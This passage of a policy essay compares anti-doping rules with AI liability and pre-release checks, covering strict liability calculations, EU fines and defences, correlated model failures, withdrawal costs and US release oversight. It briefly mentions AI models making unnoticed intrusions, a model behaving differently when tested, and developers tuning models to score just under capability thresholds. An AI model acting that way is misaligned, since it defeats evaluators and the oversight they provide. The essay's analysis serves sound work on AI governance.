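Subtracting the first from the second shows that testing is better when

**q(P − G) > c**

The left side is the value of the test to the developer. With probability q, testing lets the developer avoid a penalty of P but means giving up the gain G.

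If the authority punishes only developers who knew of the hazard, a developer that skips the test keeps G whatever the model turns out to be, because it cannot have known. A developer that tests still expects (1 − q)G − c, which is always less. Testing can only lose it money, through the cost of the test or a cancelled release.

With invented values of G = 100, P = 1,000 and c = 10, the developer can expect the following:

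| Rule | Chance of hazard (q) | Release untested | Test first | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0.05 | 50 | 85 | Test |
| Strict liability | 0.01 | 90 | 89 | Release untested |
| Only knowing violators pay | 0.05 | 100 | 85 | Release untested |
| Only knowing violators pay | 0.01 | 100 | 89 | Release untested |

Under strict liability, testing is worthwhile at a 5% chance of hazard because 0.05 × 900 is 45, which is more than 10. At a 1% chance, the test is worth only 9, so it is not worthwhile. The break-even point is about 1.1%.

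The q in these formulas is the developer's own estimate. If the true chance is 5% but the developer sincerely believes it is 1%, it will skip the test despite the threat of a penalty. A larger penalty would persuade it to test, because at P = 2,000 the test is worth 19 even to a developer that puts the chance at 1%. Ignorance therefore weakens deterrence under strict liability but doesn't remove it, whereas a knowledge requirement removes it and rewards developers for not testing.

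P must also account for delay and the chance that the developer is never caught. Suppose a later retest has a 50% chance of finding the hazard, the penalty comes four years after release, and the developer discounts future money by 10% a year. To make P equal 1,000, the authority would have to set the actual penalty at about 2,930. If the authority could not collect that much, the developer might release a model it knew to be hazardous. This problem becomes serious when penalties are smaller than the harm.

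Real tests miss some hazards. If the test finds only half of them, the developer still pays the full penalty for the rest, and the value of testing at q = 0.05 falls from 45 to 22.5. Testing is still worth its cost of 10, but the break-even chance doubles to about 2.2%.

Sport's sliding scale of fault is useful here. Suppose the authority halves the penalty for a developer that ran a proper test and missed the hazard. Testing is then worth 35 instead of 22.5, because it may find the hazard and reduces the penalty if it doesn't. A lighter penalty for careful developers can therefore produce more testing than a uniform one. But developers who expect a lighter penalty have less reason to build a better test, and some will be tempted to run a poor one for show. The authority would have to define a proper test in advance.

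The Code also puts the burden of proof on athletes, who normally get the full four years if they can't explain a positive sample. If a developer likewise faced the full penalty unless it could produce records of careful testing, destroying those records would hurt it. If liability instead required knowledge, the developer would have an incentive to destroy the records, because they could only be used against it. Putting the burden of proof on developers would also make late retesting fairer to them than it is to athletes. Sinner's explanation rested on a bank record and on interviews held within months. An athlete whose sample tests positive eight years later may have no way of tracing the source, but a company that knows it will need its test results can keep them for that long.

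### The EU defence for undiscoverable defects

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, comes close to strict liability, because people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A hospital could not use it to recover the cost of cleaning up after a cyberattack, though an injured patient might have a claim.

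A manufacturer can escape liability for a defect by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it while the manufacturer controlled the product. Lawyers call this the development risk defence.

The word "objective" makes the defence narrower than it may sound. The EU's previous directive on product liability contained a similar defence, and in 1997 the Court of Justice ruled that it depended on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer knew or what was normal in its industry. A developer that never looked would therefore get no protection if a known method would have revealed the problem. The first published test of GPT-4 Turbo's hacking skill greatly understated it. In that case, a court would ask whether the better tools were already accessible to developers.

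The defence helps a developer that could not have discovered the defect. In anti-doping, by contrast, it did not help Bilonog that the methods that exposed him were new. Under the directive, a retest could help both sides. If a method invented in 2029 showed that a model released in 2027 had been dangerous, the victim would have evidence of a defect, and the developer would have evidence that nobody could have discovered it in 2027.

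A developer may lose the defence after release, because the defence also depends on what became discoverable while the manufacturer had control. The developer of a hosted model keeps control for as long as it offers the model, so if it was still running the model in 2029, it could hardly claim ignorance after the new method appeared. A developer that had published the weights could argue that its control ended on the day of release. That argument might fail, because the directive treats the ability to supply updates as a form of control. If it succeeded, developers that publish weights would have a stronger defence than those that host their models, even though published weights cannot be recalled.

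Sport and EU law also differ on who should bear the loss when nobody is to blame. A blameless athlete's result is still disqualified, and the other competitors move up. Under EU law, a manufacturer that proves a defect was undiscoverable does not have to compensate the victim. For serious harm to strangers, sport's rule seems better, because the developer at least chose to release the model, earned money from it and could have bought insurance.

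EU countries may remove the defence in some circumstances. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep such rules or introduce them for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. A country could try to remove the defence for advanced AI models.

### Proposals for strict AI liability

In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, backed by compulsory insurance. The European Commission preferred liability based on fault. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

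In the United States, law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. His main objection to negligence law is that a victim must identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. If nobody knows how to make a system reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, and the victim would lose the case.

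In the simple model, strict liability affects the developer's decision even when no test can reveal the hazard. The developer can then only choose whether to release, and with the invented numbers it will hold the AI system back if it thinks the chance of a hazard is above 10%. A negligence rule would let it release at any level of risk, as long as it had taken every known precaution.

Strict liability is harder to justify when a criminal misuses a model. A criminal who uses a model to attack a bank has chosen to do so, and the law does not usually make a crowbar's manufacturer pay for a burglary. If developers had to pay whenever a criminal used a model, they would often be paying for crimes that would have happened anyway. This is a good reason to limit strict liability to listed capabilities that add substantially to what the criminal could already do. It is a weaker reason to reject strict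 liability altogether, because a model, unlike a crowbar, can give a criminal new skills.

### Unfairness, disclosure and small developers

The oldest objection to strict liability is that it punishes the innocent. In *The Anti-Doping Dilemma*, Patel, Haberlin-Chambers and Brecker describe a professional boxer who received a four-year ban after a positive test, although he argued that he had not taken the substance intentionally. They discuss calls to match penalties more closely to culpability, and quote an athlete who found the loss of identity worse than the ban.

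The complaint has merit, but it is mainly about the ban. The Code already adjusts bans for fault, and the boxer's case suggests that the real hardship falls on people who may be innocent but can't prove it. A company is better able than an athlete to keep proof, and it doesn't lose its identity by paying a fine, as an athlete might when banned, though its employees may lose their jobs.

The fairest rules for AI would probably separate remedies from punishment, as the Code separates disqualifying a result from banning an athlete. A developer would have to restrict or repair a hazardous model and compensate the people it had harmed, whether or not the developer could have known about the hazard. Punishment would depend on fault, from none for a developer that could not have found out to the maximum for one that knew. Sinner's case ended much like this, as he lost his result but received only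 a short ban.

A more practical worry is that strict liability discourages disclosure. A developer that discovers a hazard after release pays the penalty if it reports the hazard, but if it stays quiet, it pays only if someone else finds out. If the chance of that is 30%, silence costs it 30% of the penalty on average, so an authority would have to offer a discount of more than 70% to make disclosure cheaper.

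WADA has the same problem and deals with it by offering leniency. An athlete who confesses before anyone else has evidence can have the ban cut by up to half. Athletes who help expose other people's violations can have up to three-quarters of their ban suspended. WADA advises that the reduction for a confession should depend on how likely the athlete was to be caught, as in the calculation above. But a maximum reduction of half is enough only if the chance of being caught is at least 50%. For AI the chance may be much lower, as the unnoticed intrusions by Anthropic's models suggest.

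An authority could therefore waive the whole fine for prompt disclosure but still require the developer to fix the model and compensate victims. Similarly, under WADA's rules, an athlete who gives this help may avoid part of the ban but does not get the medal back. A developer facing large claims from victims would still have a reason to stay silent, and the obvious way to offset that would be heavier penalties for concealment.

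Small developers raise a different problem. If a start-up expects to gain only 5 from a release, it can't justify a test that costs 10. If the model also has a 5% chance of being hazardous and the penalty is 1,000, releasing it untested carries an expected penalty of 50, so the start-up abandons the release. That may be the right outcome for a dangerous model, but the developer's gain can be a poor measure of a model's value, especially if users get it free. And if the start-up has only 20 in the bank, a penalty of 1,000 deters it no more than bankruptcy would, so it may release the model untested.

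Sport is more lenient with athletes below the professional level. Under WADA's rules, recreational athletes who were not significantly at fault can receive anything from a reprimand to a two-year ban, and they do not have to show how the substance entered their body. An AI authority could likewise reduce fines for small developers, but a small company can release a model that is as dangerous as a large company's and harms people just as badly.

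Cheaper tests would help more. If a public institute ran the test and the developer's share of the cost fell from 10 to 1, a developer with the original gain of 100 would find testing worthwhile whenever the chance of a hazard exceeded about 0.11%. To get the same result through the penalty alone, the authority would have to raise it from 1,000 to 9,100, which is more than most small developers could pay.

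## One athlete compared with a system used by millions

A runner who dopes in an eight-lane final cheats the seven others and perhaps a few who were eliminated in earlier rounds. Software, unlike athletes, can be copied for almost nothing, so even a small company's model can reach millions of people. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview with Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products.

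These people do not all use the same model, since ChatGPT runs several at once and OpenAI replaces them often. But even a model that served a tenth of them would have 120 million users a week. This difference in scale makes most of hazard assessment harder than anti-doping, though choosing which model to test is much easier than choosing which athlete to test.

### Flaws that every copy shares

One athlete may dope while the rest of the field is clean, but every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Failures that tend to happen together in this way are called correlated.

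Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different program to sort emergency calls, and each program has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. On average, 10 hospitals will have a flawed program, and the number will rarely exceed 20. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same AI model, which also has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. The average is still 10, but either no hospital has the flaw or all 1,000 do. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, rises from about 3 to almost 100.

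If ten hospitals send ambulances to the wrong place, neighbouring hospitals can take some of the patients, but none would be left to help if all 1,000 did so on the same night. Using a second copy of the model to check the first would not help much, because it would probably make the same mistake.

Real copies are less uniform than this, because companies give the same model different instructions, tools and filters, and some fine-tune it. A flaw may therefore cause harm in one product and none in another. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a congressional report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and its assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb's changes may have removed some of Qwen's flaws, but a remaining flaw that appeared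 in one interaction in 10,000 would occur about eight times a day in this assistant alone.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) point out that companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. If a hospital bought two such products so that one could back up the other, both might be built on the same model and share its flaws.

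Shared weights also have an advantage, because an evaluator who finds a flaw in one copy learns something about all of them, and the developer of a hosted model can fix every copy at once. Catching one doped runner reveals little about other runners, and banning that runner does not stop others from doping.

### Organised doping and little-used models

Doping is sometimes organized. East Germany doped thousands of athletes, and in 2016 the lawyer Richard McLaren, investigating for WADA, found that more than 1,000 Russian athletes were involved in or benefited from an official scheme to hide positive tests. Failures in sport can also be correlated without anyone planning them. *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year*, in Athletics Illustrated, reports that 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for the same heart drug in 2021. WADA accepted that contaminated food was the cause.

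Correlated failure happens in sport too, but it takes more work to spread there. East German officials had to get pills to each athlete through coaches and doctors, year after year, and any of those people could later testify. For an AI model's flaw to reach another million users, they only have to sign up.

Sports bodies responded to the Russian scheme by acting against the organisation as well as individuals. In 2015 athletics' world federation suspended the whole Russian federation, which barred some athletes whom nobody had accused. It makes sense to act at the source when many cases share one, and for AI this is another reason to direct penalties at the developer rather than at each business that has installed its model.

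Many AI models also have few users. Download sites are full of fine-tuned versions that hardly anyone has tried, and if one gives bad medical advice, few people will receive it. An authority worried only about accidents could reasonably ignore these models.

Misuse is different because a single user can do harm with a dangerous capability. The House Homeland Security Committee describes attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The banks' customers were at risk whether or not they had heard of DeepSeek. An exemption for little-used models should therefore depend on what a model can do as well as how many people use it.

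### Testing every model

Laboratories reported 288,865 doping samples to WADA in 2023, and 0.80% of them showed signs of a banned substance or method (an "adverse analytical finding"), according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Athletics Illustrated reports that the number of samples rose by 3.2% in 2024, to about 298,000. The *Activity Report* (2026) of the French anti-doping agency, AFLD, cites a WADA figure of 0.78% for adverse findings in 2024, or roughly 2,300. The number of dopers behind these findings was lower, because one athlete can account for several findings and some athletes have medical permission.

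Anti-doping agencies collect many samples overall but few from each athlete. The International Testing Agency (ITA, 2026) took 41,770 samples from 17,300 athletes in 2025, an average of 2.4 each. *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport* uses American records of 13,646 athletes, and those without a sanction had given a median of two samples.

Testing reaches a larger share of elite athletes. The Star's *Four per cent increase* (2024) reports that the ITA tested about 39% of the athletes at the Paris Olympics, and that nearly 90% had taken at least one test in the six months before. But a drug may have left the body by the day of the test, and even an athlete whom every authority tests gives samples on only a few days a year.

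Nobody knows how much doping this misses. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* notes that 0.5% of tests at the 2011 world athletics championships were positive, while an anonymous survey suggested that 43.6% of athletes had doped in the past year. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports a second survey from the same championships. Each athlete read five statements, four about birthdays and one admitting to doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so if nobody had doped, the average answer would have been two. The excess over two gives the share of athletes who admitted to doping, without identifying them.

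The second survey put doping at 21.2%, with an error range of about 10% to 33%. Nearly a third of the athletes appeared not to have followed the instructions, and Petróczi and colleagues advise against treating either survey's figure as the true rate. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* reports a lower estimate of 6.5% to 9.2%, based on asking American athletes directly. All these figures are still far above 0.78%.

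Anti-doping agencies can test only a small part of what athletes do, so they rely on athletes' fear of being picked for a test. They also try to pick the right athletes. In 2025 the French agency sent testers on 47 assignments because of tip-offs and other intelligence. These led to 11 violations, five of them for conduct such as refusing or evading the test. Across the agency's whole annual programme, 0.82% of samples were positive.

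An AI authority would not have to choose which frontier models, the most capable of their time, to test. There is no official count of these models, and the number depends on how they are defined. But if 15 developers each released four a year, an authority could test all 60. It would not have to guess how many untested models were dangerous.

An assessor should not have to search for the models either. The European Commission explains that, under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and that it can request access to a model for evaluation.

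The money required is modest for a government. The French agency has an operating budget of €11.3 million, or about €1,000 for each of the 11,159 samples in its annual programme, although the budget also covers education and investigations. National agencies spend around half their budgets on tests by officers who go out to collect samples, according to *Exploring the perceptions of athletes and DCOs on the remote sampling procedure*. AI evaluators don't need to send anyone out to collect samples. Divided among 60 models, the French budget would come to nearly €190,000 each. That may be too little for a thorough evaluation with outside experts, but a government could afford several times as much.

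Testing every model also makes a given penalty more effective. Suppose an authority tests one model in ten, detects half of the hazards in the models it tests, and imposes a fine of 1,000. A developer with a hazardous model faces an expected fine of 50. If the authority tests every model, the expected fine rises to 500 with no change in the law.

However, even evaluators who test every model cannot test everything a model might do, so they have to sample situations instead of athletes. If a failure does not appear in *n* independent trials, a standard rule puts its rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If evaluators ran as many trials in a year as laboratories analyse doping samples, each of the 60 models would get about 5,000 trials. If a failure appeared in none of them, its rate would be below about 0.06%, with the same confidence.

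If 120 million people each make one comparable request a week, even a failure rate of 0.06% means 72,000 failures a week. To show that there would be fewer than one a week, evaluators would need 360 million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it.

Evaluators can do better than random trials by testing where they expect failures, much as the French agency followed its tip-offs. They would still miss failures they did not think to look for. They also could not test every modified version of an open-weight model, since they would not know about most of them. But they could at least test every original model, and no sports authority can do anything comparable with athletes.

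### Fines, bans and harm that nobody can pay for

A four-year ban can end an athlete's career, and even a ban of two years or less can keep them out of an Olympics. In French cases in 2025, 32% of sanctions were bans of four years or more, and 60% were for two years or less.

The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This maximum can be proportionally largest for small companies, because €15 million is more than 3% of any turnover below €500 million.

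| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

The company in the last row is about the size of Alphabet, for which the maximum fine is about 11 days' sales. A small company could in theory lose almost a third of a year's sales, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

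The Commission may also be slow to fine anyone. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it describes technical discussions with developers as its preferred first step, and developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

A fine of eleven days' sales can still be a strong incentive. Alphabet would rather pay for a test than lose €9 billion, so the maximum fine is probably high enough to make a large developer follow a procedure. But it is much too low to reflect the harm from a catastrophe. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage, about as much as Alphabet's maximum fine. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. AI did not cause either disaster, but they give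 an idea of what a major cyberattack or an engineered pandemic could cost.

A fine also goes to the public budget, so victims have to sue for compensation, and they cannot collect more than the developer has. Economists call this limit the judgment-proof problem. It affects what a company does before the harm as well as who pays afterwards.

Suppose a precaution costs €10 million and removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would do €100 billion of harm. On average, it prevents €1 billion of harm, a hundred times its cost. But a developer worth €500 million can lose only that much, so the precaution saves the developer €5 million on average, and the developer has no financial reason to pay €10 million for it. A developer worth €50 billion would save €500 million and would take the precaution, but it would still count only half of the harm and would turn down some other precautions worth taking.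 A pandemic could do far more harm than any AI developer is worth, so every developer has too little financial reason to guard against one.

Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that expected to pay would insist on precautions and charge careless developers more. But insurers can also go bankrupt. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a common fund, but the law limits the industry's total payment, and victims depend on Congress for anything above that limit.

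Gabriel Weil, who argued for treating advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, also proposes that courts add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when a model's fault could have caused one but caused only harm that its developer can afford to pay for. The developer would then pay while it still had money. This works only if a smaller accident comes first, and the court would have to estimate damages for a disaster that had not happened.

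Sports bodies also have trouble collecting money, as the IAAF found when it tried to recover prizes. They rely mainly on bans, which work just as well against an athlete who is broke. The equivalent for a hosted model is suspension. A company with only one product would lose as much from an 11-day suspension as from the maximum fine. When Claude Fable 5 went offline for 19 days in June 2026, Anthropic lost up to 5% of a year's sales of that model, although some customers presumably moved to its other models. Nobody had to calculate damages or prove that Anthropic could pay. But a suspension also takes the model away from its users.

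### Users who lose a model

Innocent people sometimes share a doping penalty. On 22 August 2008 Jamaica won the men's 4 × 100 metres relay at the Beijing Olympics in a world record time. Nesta Carter ran the first leg, and the Beijing laboratory found nothing in his post-race urine sample. A retest in 2016 found methylhexaneamine, a banned stimulant. In January 2017 the IOC disqualified the whole team and ordered the return of the medals, so Michael Frater, Usain Bolt and Asafa Powell lost theirs because of Carter's sample. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) dismissed Carter's appeal and noted that his degree of fault was irrelevant because the case concerned only the results in Beijing.

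Bolt lost his ninth Olympic gold medal. According to AP, he posted on social media that he accepted the rules and that the joy of winning with his teammates would last.

The penalty was hard on the other three runners, but it is defensible. A relay team has only one time, and if the stimulant made Carter faster, it improved the time all four shared. Disqualifying Jamaica also moved the clean teams behind it up a place. Neither argument applies to people who use an AI model to run a small business.

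Users reacted strongly when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Some people complained that they had built their work around the old model. Others were attached to its manner, and a few compared the change to losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

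This was a commercial decision, and OpenAI could reverse it without putting anyone in danger. An authority that withdrew a hazardous model would face the same anger and would have to keep the model withdrawn anyway. Most users do switch to other models, though. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, by the company's count.

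Businesses can find it harder to switch. The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese open-weight models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the chairmen warned that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but their foreword uses those terms for the general pattern. About AI models specifically, it says that replacing the adapted versions can take months and that finding them is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

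Months seems more plausible for one company that knows which models it runs. It could well take years for a whole economy, in which many companies do not know. The chairmen also want American companies to use American models, so they have reasons to stress the danger of depending on Chinese ones.

Bot Mutiny notes that Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid the Chinese developers of the models they used. If the US government ordered both companies to remove the models, the companies would bear nearly the whole cost, because they would have to pay for replacements and the developers would lose no sales to them. Such an order might still be worth giving to protect the public, but it would be a poor way to punish a developer.

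For accidents, having more users does not necessarily make it harder to justify withdrawing a model. If each serious incident does €10 million of harm, the earlier invented rate of one per 100 million user-days works out to 10 cents of harm per user per day. Withdrawing the model is worthwhile if the average user loses less than 10 cents a day by moving to the next-best model. The total harm and the total loss both grow in proportion to the number of users, so the answer is the same for 10,000 people as for a billion.

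The number of users affects the case for withdrawal when the harm comes from misuse. If a handful of criminals cause all the harm, having another million ordinary users means that withdrawing the model deprives more people of it without preventing any more harm. In that case, closing the criminals' accounts or filtering their requests, if effective, is better than switching off the model.

When a system with many users is withdrawn, they also need a replacement. Other developers could probably take on 10,000 new customers overnight, but might not have enough computers for 100 million. In February 2026 ChatGPT already had more than 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. A business that can't tolerate a long interruption can test a second model in advance and keep it ready. It would need to check whether the second model was adapted from the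 first, because it might then have the same fault and have to be withdrawn on the same day.

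## Which checks have to come before release

Businesses would seldom have to replace a model at short notice if evaluators found its worst hazards before anyone depended on it. A pre-release check is a test whose result can delay, restrict or stop a model's release. Anti-doping has a precedent for such checks. Its best-known cases end with officials taking back medals years later, but sports bodies also act before races. In 1997, cycling began to bar riders even if nobody had shown that they had doped.

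### How sports bodies act before a race

Athletes often dope in training, so a test on race day can come too late. *Blood Testing for Professional Cyclists* (Martin, Ashenden and colleagues, 1997) reports that one promising laboratory method in the mid-1990s could confirm EPO use only for up to three days after the last injection. The extra red blood cells lasted longer, so a rider could stop injecting a few days before a race, test negative and keep the benefit. The method would have worked only with surprise samples taken outside competition.

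*Doping and anti-doping in cycling* (Schumacher, 2016) describes signs that riders did time their doping in this way. After a urine test for EPO came into use in the early 2000s, an unnaturally large number of blood samples contained very few young red blood cells. This happens when someone stops taking EPO after the body has cut its own production to compensate. The pattern almost disappeared after 2008, when cycling introduced the biological passport, a record of each rider's blood values over time.

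The Code also makes some athletes wait before they return to competition. Those who retire while in the group with the highest priority for testing must give six months' written notice and make themselves available for tests before they compete again, unless WADA grants an exemption. The rule applies even if nobody has accused them of doping. It prevents athletes from doping in retirement, when testers can't reach them, and competing again a week later.

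When a laboratory reports a positive sample for one of the substances least likely to have an innocent explanation, Article 7.4.1 requires a provisional suspension. The suspension starts when the authority notifies the athlete, before any hearing. The athlete can get it lifted by producing good evidence that the case is likely to end without a ban, and can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which must hear the appeal quickly. If the second portion of the sample doesn't confirm the result, the suspension ends, and the athlete can rejoin the event if that is still possible.

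A provisional suspension comes before a verdict but still depends on evidence of a violation, which cycling did not have for EPO in the 1990s.

### The 1997 haematocrit rule

Haematocrit is the percentage of blood volume made up of cells, mainly red ones. EPO raises it, so the blood carries more oxygen, but a very high haematocrit can be dangerous. On 24 January 1997 the UCI, cycling's world federation, met scientists and representatives of teams and riders in Geneva. They agreed that a man with a haematocrit above 50% could not start a race. The limit for women was 47%. Cyclingnews' *Second Edition News for January 26, 1997* (1997) quoted the UCI's president, Hein Verbruggen: "It's a health-control; not a doping-control." A UCI medical official compared the check to examining a boxer before a fight.

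In *The Health Tests*, a later defence of his record, Verbruggen acknowledges that the UCI's motive was to combat EPO. Laboratories had announced one test after another that proved unusable. A high haematocrit could not prove doping, because altitude training and dehydration raise it too. The UCI therefore could not punish the rider as a doper, but it could make him rest for two weeks on the ground that racing might harm him.

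Officials first applied the rule at that spring's Paris–Nice race, where three of the 20 riders they tested were over the limit. The three could not compete for 15 days. Martin and colleagues report that the riders also had to pay 1,000 Swiss francs each, although the UCI had announced in January that there would be no sanction beyond the 15 days.

Some riders over the limit were probably clean. Martin and colleagues examined 360 blood samples from leading Australian road cyclists, whom they had little reason to suspect of taking EPO, and found that 10 of them, or 2.8%, had a haematocrit of 50% or more. At that rate, 1,000 tests of clean riders would produce about 28 false alarms. This could explain any one of the three results over the limit at Paris–Nice, but would not easily explain all three, since the chance of three or more false alarms among 20 clean riders is only about 2%.

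Posture alone could decide the outcome of a test. In an example from Martin and colleagues, a rider whose haematocrit is 49% when seated stands for half an hour, loses 6% of the fluid in his blood to the surrounding tissue, and then measures 50.5%. The UCI tried to prevent this by testing riders seated, in the morning, before breakfast.

The limit was also a compromise. The UCI had first proposed 53%, three standard deviations above the normal average, and lowered it so that every team's delegate would agree. Schumacher calls the method unscientific and notes that it missed dopers too. Riders could take EPO until their hematocrit was just under 50%, and a saline infusion could lower it within minutes. Still, the rule limited the most extreme doping, and the UCI used the results to choose which riders to test for drugs.

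This part of anti-doping most resembles a pre-release check. An evaluator who finds that a model gives novices real help with a biological weapon doesn't have to ask whether its developer intended this, knew about it or was careless. The check is also easier to justify for a model than for a cyclist, because the danger is mostly to other people and the evaluator can openly measure what they are looking for.

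The rule's faults would carry over as well. Any threshold for a dangerous capability will be partly negotiated, and a developer that knows the threshold can train a model to score just below it. Cycling could tolerate a crude test because a mistake kept a clean rider out of racing for only two weeks. Even that could be a serious loss. Officials removed Marco Pantani from the 1999 Giro d'Italia while he was leading it.

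### When liability can replace a prior check

Checking everything in advance is expensive, and for many risks the threat of having to pay for harm afterwards is enough. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published 1984) identifies four conditions that determine which approach works better.

One condition is whether the company or the authority knows more about the risks. If the company knows more, it can choose sensible precautions itself once it knows it will have to pay for harm. If the authority knows more, it should set the precautions. Liability also works badly if the company could not pay for all the harm, or if victims might never sue it. The last condition is administrative cost. Liability is often cheap to run because courts act only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to inspect even careful companies.

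| Condition | Athlete | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Usually the athlete | The developer knows the model; a government may know more about attackers | Nobody can observe most of the use |
| Can the injurer pay? | Largely: officials can take back the result and the medal | For ordinary harm, but not for a catastrophe | The same, and the developer may have earned little from the model |
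| Can it escape suit? | Less easily while a sample is in storage | Sometimes: logs can link harm to the model, but the developer keeps them | Often: a private copy sends no records to anyone |
| What would a prior check cost? | A great deal, if it covered every athlete before every race | Little per user, since one check covers them all | Little per copy, though modified copies may behave differently |

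For athletes, the four conditions mostly favour acting afterwards, which is what sports bodies do. The haematocrit rule was an exception, but it also fits the analysis, because riders might not have known how dangerous their own blood was, and a later penalty would not have helped a rider who died.

Whether a hosted model needs a check before release depends on the scale of harm it could contribute to. A developer can pay for the damage from a few intrusions, and it has the logs and expertise to prevent them, so liability could prevent much of this harm if a court could make the developer hand over the logs. But no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and intelligence agencies may know things about foreign weapons programmes that a developer can't find out. The few capabilities that could contribute to harm on that scale therefore need a check before release.

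Open weights need checks before release for a wider range of harms, mainly because their developers are more likely to escape being sued. Suppose a precaution removes a 1% chance of €100 million of harm, and the developer could pay the full amount. The precaution is worth €1 million to society. If victims would trace the harm and win in court six times out of ten, it saves the developer €600,000 on average. If they would succeed only one time in ten, because the attacker ran a renamed copy on a private computer, it saves the developer €100,000. A precaution that cost €300,000 would be worth taking for society in both cases, but the developer would have a financial reason to take it only in the first.

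A regulator can also err by demanding too much from safe developers and too little from dangerous ones. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that because liability and regulation are both flawed, it is generally better to use them together. For AI, a check before release could set a minimum standard, and the threat of being sued would give a developer that knows its model is unusually risky a reason to exceed it. Passing the check should therefore not protect a developer from later lawsuits.

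### Government influence over American releases

No US law requires developers to pass a federal test before they release a frontier model, but they can submit models to CAISI voluntarily. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory tests, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. If CAISI spent all of it on the 60 frontier models a year assumed earlier, it would have $250,000 for each.

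The government has still influenced releases considerably, notably through its June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5. Sexton argues that the White House in effect already has a veto but uses it without a procedure. The officials who acted on Amazon's report about Fable had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, and they did not explain publicly why they later lifted the controls. Sexton also complains that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable and that the government issued no such order for it. That comparison is weaker, because it relies on an article about the two models' coding ability, which is little evidence of how their safeguards compare.

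On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. They include independent audits and protection against models gaining unintended access to other systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The article also reports that President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

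The accord contained no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to meet to review compliance.

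The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to hold a model back until its auditor is satisfied. An auditor hired under the accord might find a hazard before release, but the developer would still decide what to do about it. So far, developers' own rules have been the main pre-release check.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI applied its rules to two models in late summer 2026. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

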